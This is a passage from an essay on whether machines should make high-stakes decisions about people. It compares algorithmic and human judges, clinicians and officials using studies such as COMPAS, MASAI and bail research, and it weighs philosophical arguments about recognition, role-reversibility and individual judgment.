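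Another difference between machines and officials is that officials don't all make the same mistakes, so a claimant whom one official wrongly refuses may succeed with another. If one program decides every claim, it will probably repeat its mistake for everyone in the same position. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that graded 247 students and recorded the grades before anyone checked them. Students filed 23 appeals, 13 of which came from one recurring error. The error was easy to correct for every student it affected, which is an advantage over having to retrain a hundred officials. But appeals are likely to miss grades that are too high, because students have little reason to complain about them.

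Using a second program to check the first may not help much, because both may fail at the same tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight AI models on 2,876 visual tasks, three times each, and all eight failed the same 16 per cent of the tasks every time. That figure does not include GPT-6 Astra, a newer model the researchers added later.

In the expected-loss formula, 600 unrelated mistakes count the same as one mistake repeated 600 times. But the total number of unrelated mistakes tends to stay fairly steady from year to year, whereas a single undiscovered flaw might affect nobody or thousands of people. An agency might reasonably accept a slightly higher expected loss to avoid a terrible year.

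### Consistency and rare disasters

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a machine will get the same kind of case right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four closely related versions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the different versions.

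The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these are not failure rates for ordinary work. Repeated tries also explain some of the drop, because a system with a random 3 per cent chance of error on each try has only about an 89 per cent chance of being right four times in a row.

If the agency makes one decision per claim, it needs the single-try figure for the formula. Consistency still matters, because two families in the same circumstances should get the same answer and a long job may fail if any step goes wrong. But a machine can be consistently wrong. For this reason *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about patients' health records, measures both how often a system is right on every attempt and how often it gives the same verdict every time, right or wrong. Running a program again can show staff that its answers vary, but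 it won't reveal an error the program makes every time.

Very rare failures are harder still to rule out. If a machine has a probability *p* of causing a disaster on each independent use, the chance of *n* uses without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean record over *n* uses is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a disaster rate of up to about 3/*n*. A radiation machine that had given 10,000 treatments without a fatal overdose might still kill three patients in every 10,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million clean treatments, and they would have to resemble the treatments that hospitals actually give, because repeating one easy case would show almost nothing about the others.

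Moor pointed out that a program that generally does well may have hidden bugs. To prevent a rare disaster, inspecting the program or fitting a device that physically limits the dose a machine can give may be more useful than running many more tests.

### How good is good enough?

The expected-loss rule has no fixed pass mark, because the machine only has to do better than the alternative. An agency may still want a fixed pass mark to write into a contract or regulation.

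Volokh's standard is the average person who now does the job. Judging a machine against that person makes sense for benefit claims, since claimants can't choose their official, but it makes less sense in medicine, where some patients have an excellent specialist and others have no doctor at all.

Requiring the machine to match the best person would protect patients who have an excellent specialist and leave some room for mistakes in the testing. But very few people get the best person. Suppose the agency's best official makes fewer errors of both kinds than the machine. If the agency waits for the machine to match her, most claimants will still get the other officials, and the officials as a group don't meet that standard either. At *r* = 3, the delay adds 240 units of loss for every 10,000 claims.

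A fixed safety level, such as no more than one fatal overdose in a million treatments, doesn't depend on how well people do the job. That is useful when no person currently does it, or when a failure would be so terrible that being slightly safer than people is not very reassuring. But used alone, a fixed level could rule out a machine that would kill fewer patients than the staff do now, or allow one that would kill more.

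For most purposes, the first step should be to compare the machine's decisions with those people would actually get without it, using a publicly defended ratio for how much worse one kind of error is than another. A separate limit on disasters is worth adding where one flaw could cause failures everywhere at once. But if the present arrangement carries the same danger and also breaks the limit, enforcing the limit only against the machine preserves the more dangerous option.

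### Who has to prove it, and for how long?

Trials often end without a clear answer. In a trial of 500 claims, the error rates in the example would produce about 24 wrongful refusals by officials and 18 by the machine, and a gap of six could easily be due to chance. The agency must still act, so its default matters a great deal.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show how the choice of which side bears the burden of proof affects a statistical comparison of judges with and without a program's recommendations. A researcher can assume that judges do at least as well alone and test whether the data refute this, or start from the reverse assumption. For some weightings of false positives against false negatives, the data may refute neither assumption, and then the side with the burden of proof loses.

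The people who want to introduce a machine should normally have to show that it decides well enough. They or their suppliers can usually examine and test the program, which someone whose claim the machine has refused can't do. Moor said that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence.

Nobody made the officials prove that they wrongly refuse only 12 per cent of valid claims. If the agency has never measured its own errors, supporters of the machine can't show that the machine makes fewer, and poor decisions may continue simply because they are familiar. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* says that any examiner, human or AI, needs validating, and officials should be validated too. The agency should have to publish its officials' error rates before it can hold the machine to them.

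An agency can also reasonably ask for less proof that a machine decides well when its mistakes are easy to reverse and the present service is bad. If claimants wait six months for an answer, the agency might let a promising machine grant claims immediately and leave all refusals to officials. The machine could waste some money by granting claims wrongly, but it could not turn away anyone in need.

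Any permission the agency gives should have an end date. The agency should also review the permission early if the supplier changes the program, if the mix of claims shifts, or if appeals start to cluster around one kind of case. Renewing it properly requires a fresh comparison with officials, who by then may not be deciding many claims. The agency could keep sending them a random share of claims, but they might still get worse for lack of practice. Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his skill in flying by hand. If officials lose skill in the same way, the machine could outperform them at every review without improving.

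## Do machines decide better than people?

Psychologists were comparing people's predictions with those of formulas decades before there were machine-learning programs to test. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the early results in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In a typical comparison, a clinician or counsellor thought about a case and predicted whether a student would get good grades or a paroled prisoner would offend again. The formula made the same prediction by adding up points for a few facts, such as school marks or past convictions. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl admitted "defects and ambiguities" in the evidence. Still, the formula did about as well as the person or better in all but one of the 16 to 20 comparisons he accepted.

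In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than people on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and people did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well, which still weakens the case for relying on clinicians because formulas are much cheaper.

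These studies concern one step in a decision. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl define the two methods as ways of combining existing data. The data could include an interviewer's ratings, so the formula may rely heavily on a person's judgment. People seem to be good at collecting information and worse at combining it.

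Meehl also saw that a person can know something the formula leaves out. In his example, a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. But people too often think they have found such an exception. If clinicians had usually been right to depart from the statistics, they would have beaten the formulas in more of the 136 comparisons.

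### Bail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a machine-learning program with judges who decide whether to jail people before trial. It used the records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. State law required the judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the program predicted that.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got round this partly by using differences in leniency between judges. Chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. The program chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare how many of the remaining 80 missed court with how many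 of the strict judge's 80 did. The program never releases anyone whom a judge jailed, so the behaviour of everyone it releases is on record. In comparisons of this kind, the program chose better than the stricter judges did.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the program could also release people whom judges had jailed. It could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more missed dates. For this simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on released defendants with similar records. That estimate is too optimistic if judges noticed a danger that the records don't show, such as gang membership. The program also never decided a real case, and judges may have had aims other than preventing missed court dates.

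Ben-Michael and colleagues got a much less favourable result in Dane County. They found that replacing the judge with the program would have made decisions about cash bail worse, and that the program recommended needless cash bail more often for non-white people than for white people. The two results are compatible because the programs, the places and the definitions of a mistake all differed. The Dane County program is a simple points score, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs with machine learning from a very large set of local cases. A county would therefore be wrong to buy a points score because of research on a machine-learning program, however much national evidence there was.

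### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. Among those with no new arrest, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

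Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. In both groups, roughly six in ten of those with a medium or high score were arrested again. Both sides had their figures right but disagreed about which group of people to count. ProPublica took the defendants who were not arrested again and counted how many had been labelled risky, while Northpointe took those labelled risky and counted how many were arrested again.

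Some invented numbers show how both can be true at once:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk and arrested again | 300 | 180 |
| Labelled high risk but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |

In each group, 60 per cent of the people the program labels are arrested again, which satisfies Northpointe's standard. In each group, the program also labels 60 per cent of those who are arrested again. But it labels 200 of the 500 people in group A who are not arrested again (40 per cent), compared with 120 of the 700 in group B (17 per cent).

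The gap follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group arrested again, *v* the share of labelled people arrested again, and *s* the share of those arrested again who had the label. Then:

share of harmless people labelled high risk = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*

If *v* and *s* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless the label is never wrong. In Broward County, about 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. Soon after the dispute began, several researchers, including the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that no imperfect score can meet all of these standards when the underlying rates differ.

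A better program would narrow the gap, but somebody would still have to decide which kind of equality matters most, and that is a value judgment, like the choice of *r* in the expected-loss rule. The same arithmetic applies to judges, since anyone who sorts defendants into risky and safe will fail one of the standards. Judges avoid this criticism mainly because they don't publish scores. Both sides also counted arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

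In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, with 400 people paid online to make the same predictions from short descriptions of Broward County defendants. These amateurs were right about 63 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS about 65 per cent. When the researchers took a majority vote of each group of 20, people reached 67 per cent. The amateurs roughly matched the commercial program, but they had been told after every answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such feedback. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found that people did worse than statistical models when they got no feedback.

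### Medicine

The largest recent trial, MASAI, took place in Swedish breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this arrangement or to one in which a program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. In the 2025 results, radiologists with the program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent less reading. False alarms hardly rose, from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent.

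Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some tumours would never have caused harm. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a more telling measure, because screening often missed those cancers. In results from 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that removing the second reader did no harm. The trial provides much less evidence about removing the first reader, since a radiologist still looked at every scan.

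In a 2025 test outside the clinic, Microsoft researchers gave a system built on a language model 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Working alone, the system asked questions and ordered tests step by step. Its best configuration diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly, while experienced doctors who tried some of them averaged 20 per cent.

This result doesn't show that the system is four times as good as a doctor. The researchers didn't let the doctors look anything up or ask a colleague, which a doctor with a baffling patient would do. Every patient in the set also had something unusual, so a system that always suspected a rare disease would do well there but cause many needless biopsies in a general practice. On the other hand, the language model tested is now well out of date, and newer models are almost certainly competent at such puzzles. No trial has yet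 had a current model diagnose and treat ordinary patients by itself while doctors treated a comparable group.

### Courts and offices

In their 2026 paper *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with US federal judges. They reused an experiment in which 61 judges had decided an invented lawsuit about a car accident, where the outcome depended on which state's law applied. The judges reached the legally correct result 52 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 reached it every time.

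This is good evidence against the idea that only a trained lawyer can apply a legal rule to a set of facts. But it covers only one dispute, and the judges had less than an hour and no real parties in front of them. In some versions of the case, the law also gave the judges a flexible standard, so those who departed from the expected answer may have been using discretion the law allowed them. If so, part of the machine's lead comes from marking discretion as error. In Moor's terms, the experiment made a fuzzy standard clearer than it usually is.

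Machines do less well when tested on office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six current models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it would expect of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. A small research organisation's work differs from a benefits agency's, but the result is a reason not to infer competence at a job from exam results, even excellent ones.

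### Where experts disagree

In the studies so far, the researchers could usually say what a correct answer was. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a task with fuzzy standards, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten researchers in the field, with six months to four years of experience, scored proposals written by an AI model. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

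The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher in 60 per cent of pairs. With so few pairs, the other models' results could not be distinguished from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the first 77 per cent of the time, based on scores drawn at random from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. Where another person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent, but there were only 50 such pairs.

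Some of the models' mistakes look like incompetence. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which no theory of good research could justify. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs written for different questions, so it must have done very badly on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Strength at other work didn't help much either, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of agents.

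The 77 per cent figure also calls for caution. Before discussion, and with doubtful judgments included, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues raised the figure by keeping the pairs on which agreement was most likely. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it means that experts clearly beat chance only on the clearest cases. One reader of the online announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and complained that the models had little opportunity to think and no web search. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as the correct answers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks when it disagreed with them.

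Researchers can sometimes judge decisions by their results instead of against an answer key. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design successive experiments, while a separate program did the coding for the models. It scored them on how little computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much to run.

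The two tests measure different abilities, so their results don't contradict each other. A researcher who designs a poor experiment in *TasteVal* sees the bad result and can try something else, while someone choosing between two proposals in *TASTE* gets no result. A machine's lead may depend on that feedback. The models may also judge proposals better than *TASTE* suggests, since ten people's preferences could be a poor guide to which research would have worked. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without funding some of the rejected proposals and seeing how they turn out.

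Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked language models which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependent relatives. Most models, like most people, favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured patients with more dependants, but several models did not, and one consistently favoured the patient with fewer.

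People also disagreed with each other far more than any model disagreed with itself. About 17 per cent of human answers differed from the majority answer to the question, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of the models' answers. When Dickerson and colleagues offered the option of tossing a coin, the models rarely took it. The researchers tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, and showed that training on a small number of human answers brought the models closer to people. But such a study can measure only how closely models match people. A model that matched the majority perfectly would have learned a popular view about whose life to save, and someone who thinks that dependants should not affect that choice would have no reason to call it competent.

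### The people on the other side of the comparison

Actual judges do worse than the ideal judge with whom critics of machine decisions often compare programs. In the New York data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. The researchers also trained a program to imitate the judges, including their mistakes, and found that its decisions were better than the judges' own. Such a program can do better because it leaves out whatever varies in a judge's decisions from one day to the next.

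Inconsistency between officials can be much larger. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that in the Miami immigration court one judge granted 5 per cent of Colombians' claims and another granted 88 per cent. Differences between the cases can't plausibly explain a gap of that size, so some outcomes must have depended mainly on which judge heard the case.

People can be biased as well as erratic. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* tests for bias using defendants whom a lenient judge would release and a stricter one would not. If judges hold everyone to the same standard, Black and white defendants in this borderline group should get into trouble at about the same rate after release. In Miami and Philadelphia, the white defendants got into trouble more often, which means that judges required Black defendants to be lower-risk than white defendants before releasing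 them.

None of this makes a particular program acceptable. A program trained on biased decisions can learn the bias and apply it to everyone. But a defendant who avoids the program will get one of these judges, so the program should be compared with them rather than with an ideal judge.

### What the evidence leaves of competence-based limits

The claim that experienced people generally predict behaviour better than a formula was already doubtful in 1954 and is now indefensible. A competence-based limit on machine predictions about bail, parole or school performance therefore needs evidence about the particular program, which sometimes exists, as in Dane County. In breast screening, concerns about competence no longer give much support to a rule that two radiologists must read every scan, at least in programmes like Sweden's. They still support requiring at least one, because MASAI didn't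 test screening without a radiologist. A law that kept machines from deciding straightforward questions of legal doctrine because they reason too poorly would rest on an assumption that is no longer true of current models.

The evidence supports keeping models from making the final decision on which research to fund, and probably from running an office unsupervised. These limits should be easy to revisit, because models are improving quickly at most things and some of their failures on *TASTE*, such as the effect of the order of proposals, look fixable.

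Sentencing is different because researchers have no agreed measure of a good sentence. Neither the reoffending rate of burglars who served two years nor GPT-5's perfect score on a question about state law shows whether two years was the right sentence. There is therefore no good evidence that machines sentence better or worse than judges. If the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to bring in the machine, the limit on machine sentencing stays for now.

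There appears to be no published trial in which a current model and ordinary officials decided the same benefit claims and investigators then established which was right. This gap is strange, because an agency could run such a trial while letting its officials' decisions stand, so that no family's benefits would depend on the model.

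## Is a person wronged when a machine decides correctly about them?

Suppose researchers run the missing trial and the machine performs better. Suppose they also find a convincing measure of good sentencing, and the machine beats the best judges on it. It gives the burglar two years, which is the right sentence, and its reasons are sound. The court may still have wronged him, even though it decided his case correctly.

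A correct decision can wrong someone even when no machine is involved. A surgeon who removes a tumour without the patient's consent wrongs her even if the operation saves her life, and a judge who chooses a burglar's sentence by tossing a coin wrongs him even if the sentence is right. If a machine chose the right sentence instead, any complaint the burglar had would be against the people who put the machine in charge. Philosophers and lawyers have offered three main arguments that he would have a complaint, based on recognition, reciprocity and individual judgment.

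### Recognition

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, relies on a distinction that Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. We esteem people for their merits, so a fine pianist gets more esteem than a bad one. *Recognition respect* is the respect we owe someone simply as a person, and a burglar is entitled to as much of it as anyone else. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions about someone in their care or under their authority owe that person recognition respect.
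2. Showing this respect takes a moral agent who understands what the decision will do to this particular life and accepts responsibility for it.
3. A machine is not such an agent.
4. A court that leaves the decision to a machine therefore fails to show the respect it owes, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka calls the missing element "bearing the moral weight". A judge who sends someone to prison for life should feel the gravity of it, and we would worry about one who felt nothing. A clerk who reads out a machine's sentence may feel sorry, but he hasn't decided anything. Susienka also considers the reply that a machine judge treats people as equals because it treats them all the same. She answers that identical treatment isn't recognition, which requires somebody to see the defendant as an equal.

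It is easier to see why we want judges to feel the weight of a sentence than why the burglar has a right to a judge who does. Judges who feel nothing may miss things, but that concern doesn't apply to a machine we assume is competent. Susienka's best answer is that holding one another responsible is part of how people recognise each other as moral agents. When a court punishes the burglar, it treats him as someone who has to answer for what he did. It seems odd to make him answer to a machine that never has to answer for anything itself. This explains sentencing well but medicine less well, because diagnosing a tumour doesn't involve holding the patient responsible for it.

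Huq replies that people often get very little respect from human officials. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge you in a few minutes, and may dislike you. You have to let a powerful stranger examine your failings, perhaps in public. An impersonal process would spare you this. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and suggests that a machine might also make claiming welfare less humiliating.

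Pamela McCorduck had made a similar reply to Weizenbaum in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979). Speaking for women and minorities, she said she would rather take her chances with an impartial computer. This is partly a point about competence, since prejudiced judges make worse decisions. It also assumes that the computer is impartial, and the dispute over COMPAS shows that impartiality is hard to establish or even define. But McCorduck's preference makes sense even when the sentences would be identical, because a prejudiced judge can show contempt for a defendant while giving him the right sentence, and a machine has no contempt for him.

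These replies refute the idea that a human decision is always more dignified, but they don't show that a machine gives anyone recognition respect. Someone can avoid disrespect without being respected, as a hermit does when he escapes his neighbours' rudeness. The burglar would do best with an attentive judge, though he may well do better with a machine than with a contemptuous judge. Which kind of judge he would get depends on the local courts, and we can't learn it by assuming that the machine is competent.

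Susienka accepts part of this. She allows that people whom the courts have treated unfairly may prefer an AI judge, and she would not necessarily stop them from having one. But if many people want this, she says, their society should ask why they have lost trust in each other. That is reasonable advice for a society, but it does little to help a defendant whose hearing is soon. If defendants may give up their human judge, recognition supports an opt-out or a right of appeal better than a ban.

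Huq also suspects that the need for a human decision-maker may be a passing feature of our culture, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. People once thought it rude to type a personal letter, but it stopped being rude once everyone did it. If a machine's sentence wrongs the burglar only because people take it as an insult, the wrong could likewise disappear as people get used to machine sentencing.

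But people also get used to real wrongs, as many wives once took their husbands' control of their property for granted. Susienka's complaint is that nobody took responsibility for the decision, which would be true whether or not the burglar minded. Still, her case relies heavily on machine decisions seeming disrespectful to us now. If they stopped seeming that way to anyone, she would have much less evidence that they are disrespectful.

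### Reciprocity

Tasioulas thinks that accuracy may be all-important in a diagnosis, but he objects that using a robot as a judge would sacrifice reciprocity among fellow citizens, an ideal he considers central to the rule of law. He also asks how it would feel to have our deepest interests judged by machines that do not share in human solidarity.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, turn reciprocity into a more definite requirement. They expect the usual reason for keeping people involved, that people catch machines' mistakes, to wear thin as the machines improve, so they look for one that will last:

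1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be exposed to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. A machine can't stand trial or go to prison.
3. A machine judge therefore violates democratic equality, however good its decisions are.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call the requirement *role-reversibility*, and their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors who convict a burglar know that another jury could one day convict them. This gives their verdict what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describe as a "there but for the grace of god" quality, and makes it an act of self-rule.

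Exposure to the same fate can't be all that matters, though. Radiologists can get cancer too, yet few patients would insist on a radiologist over a machine for that reason. The difference is that a diagnosis gives the patient information, whereas the burglar's fellow citizens exercise power over him when they sentence him.

Some human judges also fail a strict requirement of role-reversibility. An American immigration judge decides whether to deport people, but the government can't deport her, because she is a citizen. One could say that she might have been born elsewhere, or might some day have to flee her own country. But then she only has to be able to imagine being one of the people she judges, rather than run the same risk as them.

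In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves. It may be necessary when the judges are human, but AI judges might achieve the same ends without it. One such end could be restraint, since a judge who might herself be put on trial has a selfish reason not to make prisons unbearable or sentences cruel. The legislators who approved a sentencing machine would have that reason too, because it could sentence them.

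If restraint is the only point of role-reversibility, this reply succeeds. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that equality between judge and judged also has *process value*, which is value that comes from how or by whom a decision is made, apart from its outcome. On this view, citizens govern themselves when they judge one another, and do so less, or not at all, when a machine judges them. However, a legislature that writes the rules, watches the results and can switch the machine off is also governing. Their argument is therefore strongest where the rules leave a lot to whoever applies them.

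Tasioulas argues that when several values are at stake, there may be no single best decision, only a range of acceptable ones. Suppose that 18 months and two years are both defensible sentences for a burglary. If a machine chooses two years, its decision is correct, but 18 months would have been correct too, and nothing about the case decides between them. Tasioulas thinks we may have good reason to leave such choices to people, because people express and develop their characters by making them. That is convincing when someone is choosing a career, but it is a poor reason to let a judge's character decide whether somebody else spends six more months in prison. Tasioulas himself says that autonomy has to be balanced against treating like cases alike.

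Reciprocity is a better reason. If the arguments don't settle what the sentence should be and somebody has to choose, the burglar can ask that a fellow citizen make the choice. However, his fellow citizens could meet this demand in advance, for example by enacting a rule that the court always imposes the shortest defensible sentence.

A later article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is discretionary, so no one is entitled to it. This doesn't fully answer the argument, since the burglar may still be entitled to a chance of mercy, just as someone who buys a raffle ticket has a right to be in the draw but not to the prize.

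It is less clear what mercy would add if the machine's sentence already reflected everything that would move a wise judge, such as the burglar's remorse or his sick mother. He would serve the same time as under a human judge, and would miss only the knowledge that someone who could have been harsher had chosen not to be. That knowledge may mean a great deal to him, as forgiveness does, but it is hard to call its absence a wrong when even a human judge may refuse mercy.

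### Individual judgment

Susienka also objects to the kind of reasoning machines use. She says that she deserves a judgment about her own case, and that a machine would give her a report about people like her, based on things like her zip code and her parents' actions. Set out as an argument:

1. A person deserves a judgment based on their own conduct and circumstances.
2. A machine judges people by applying patterns it found in data about others.
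3. A machine therefore can't give anyone the judgment they deserve, even when it gives the right answer.

Susienka draws support from Nassim JafariNaimi's criticism of a thought experiment in which a bystander can stop a runaway trolley by dropping a "fat man" in front of it. We know almost nothing about the man except his weight, which makes it easy to treat him as an object.

People judge from patterns too, and Huq points out that even good judgment often rests on sound generalisations. A judge who is lenient with a burglar because he has a steady job is relying on what she believes about other men with steady jobs, and she may misremember them. Probability can inform a judgment about an individual case, although Susienka claims otherwise. If nine in ten patients with a certain kind of scan have cancer, a doctor who ignored that figure would fail his patient.

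A machine also doesn't have to ignore the particulars of a case. The Dane County program used only a person's age and criminal history, so people could fairly complain that it left out nearly everything else about them. They could make the same complaint if a clerk added up the points by hand. A current language model can read the burglar's whole file, including his own statement and a letter from his employer. As Huq says, a machine can have individual evidence while a human decision-maker relies on statistics.

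The demand for individual judgment is more convincing when a court has to establish what someone did. Huq explains why with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes it is blue now because it usually is, and a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. Both beliefs are reasonable. But if the screen had been a different colour, the friend would have noticed, and the owner would still have believed it was blue.

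Suppose that ten people were in a warehouse one night, and that nine of them were stealing. A court that convicts one of the ten on this figure alone will probably be right, but it would also have convicted him if he had been the honest one. Fingerprints inside the safe are better evidence, because an honest man would probably not have left any.

In this case a correct conviction does seem to wrong the thief. Huq explains that such convictions don't deter anyone, since honest people get the same treatment as thieves, and he regards deterrence as the state's interest and not the individual's. But individuals also have a stake in it, because they want to be able to stay out of prison by obeying the law, and a court that convicts on group figures takes that power away. However, the fault is in the evidence, since a jury could convict on the same figure and a machine could be designed not to.

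### The decision or its delivery

People who dislike the idea of a machine judge may be picturing a screen that displays "two years" before the court moves on to the next case. A court could still let a machine decide sentences without announcing them this way. It could also have a judge decide the sentence and a screen announce it. The burglar would then have reason to feel slighted, and Susienka would agree, because she thinks he deserves someone who both makes the decision and communicates it. But a judge would have considered his case, so the court would at worst have been rude to him.

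In a different court, a machine works out the sentence, but a judge then reads the file, satisfies herself that two years is right, explains it to the burglar and signs the order. By Susienka's argument, the burglar has much less to complain about, because she says respect requires a human agent to endorse the judgment for this person, aware of what it will mean for his life. She doubts that judges would really do so under pressure to agree with the machine, which is a serious practical worry but not an objection to letting a machine work out the answer.

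Good delivery can't make up for the lack of a judge who has thought about the defendant. A judge who hasn't opened a burglar's file could warmly read out the sentence a machine chose and pretend that she had decided it herself. The burglar would leave feeling that she took him seriously. If only delivery mattered, his one complaint on finding out would be that she lied. But he would surely also complain that nobody had thought about him before locking him up.

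The recognition argument therefore identifies a possible wrong, which is that no responsible person made the decision their own. Role-reversibility points to much the same wrong, provided the judge is free to refuse the machine's sentence. Neither argument shows that the burglar has a claim against having a machine do the reasoning.

### Beyond judge and defendant

Susienka limits her argument to high-stakes decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judges and defendants, doctors and patients, and fellow citizens. Because it includes fellow citizens, the argument could cover nearly every public decision, and she leaves the line to be drawn by public debate. A driver who gets an automatic speeding fine may be furious, but hardly anyone thinks the camera has degraded him. The stakes are low, and nobody would need to consider much about him as a person.

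These arguments apply less easily to business decisions. Tasioulas suggests that ranking résumés automatically may disrespect every job applicant, even if the ranking is fair. But an employer with 500 applicants has no special relationship with most of them yet, and rejecting them isn't an exercise of public power. Unless the employer promised that a person would read every résumé, the applicants' main claim is to a fair ranking.

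A benefits agency is closer to a court, because it uses public power and a family it refuses can lose its home. But an official has no real decision to take responsibility for if the law fixes a savings limit and the family is plainly over it, though the official can still be kind about the refusal. The family has a better case for wanting a person to decide if the law allows payment in cases of "exceptional hardship", because somebody then has to judge how bad its situation is.

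Tasioulas's and Susienka's views on medicine could be compatible, even though he contrasts diagnosis with sentencing and she groups doctors with judges. His example is finding a cancer, while hers include refusing to pay for a treatment that would save someone's life. Both could accept that a machine may diagnose a patient, and that a person should take responsibility for denying her treatment.

### If a machine could recognise people

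Susienka's argument assumes that a machine can't be a moral agent of the right kind. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) defends that assumption with a story about a man called Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. With intensive treatment, Zack will probably live another ten years in reduced health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethics experts would give. He does what it suggests and sleeps well.

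Sparrow thinks that Adam has behaved foolishly, but that someone who used an app to calculate mortgage payments would be sensible. Anyone can do a sum for you, because the answer is the same whoever does it. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who stays responsible for it even if an app does the thinking. If Adam comes to regret what happened to his father, he will be regretting his own choice.

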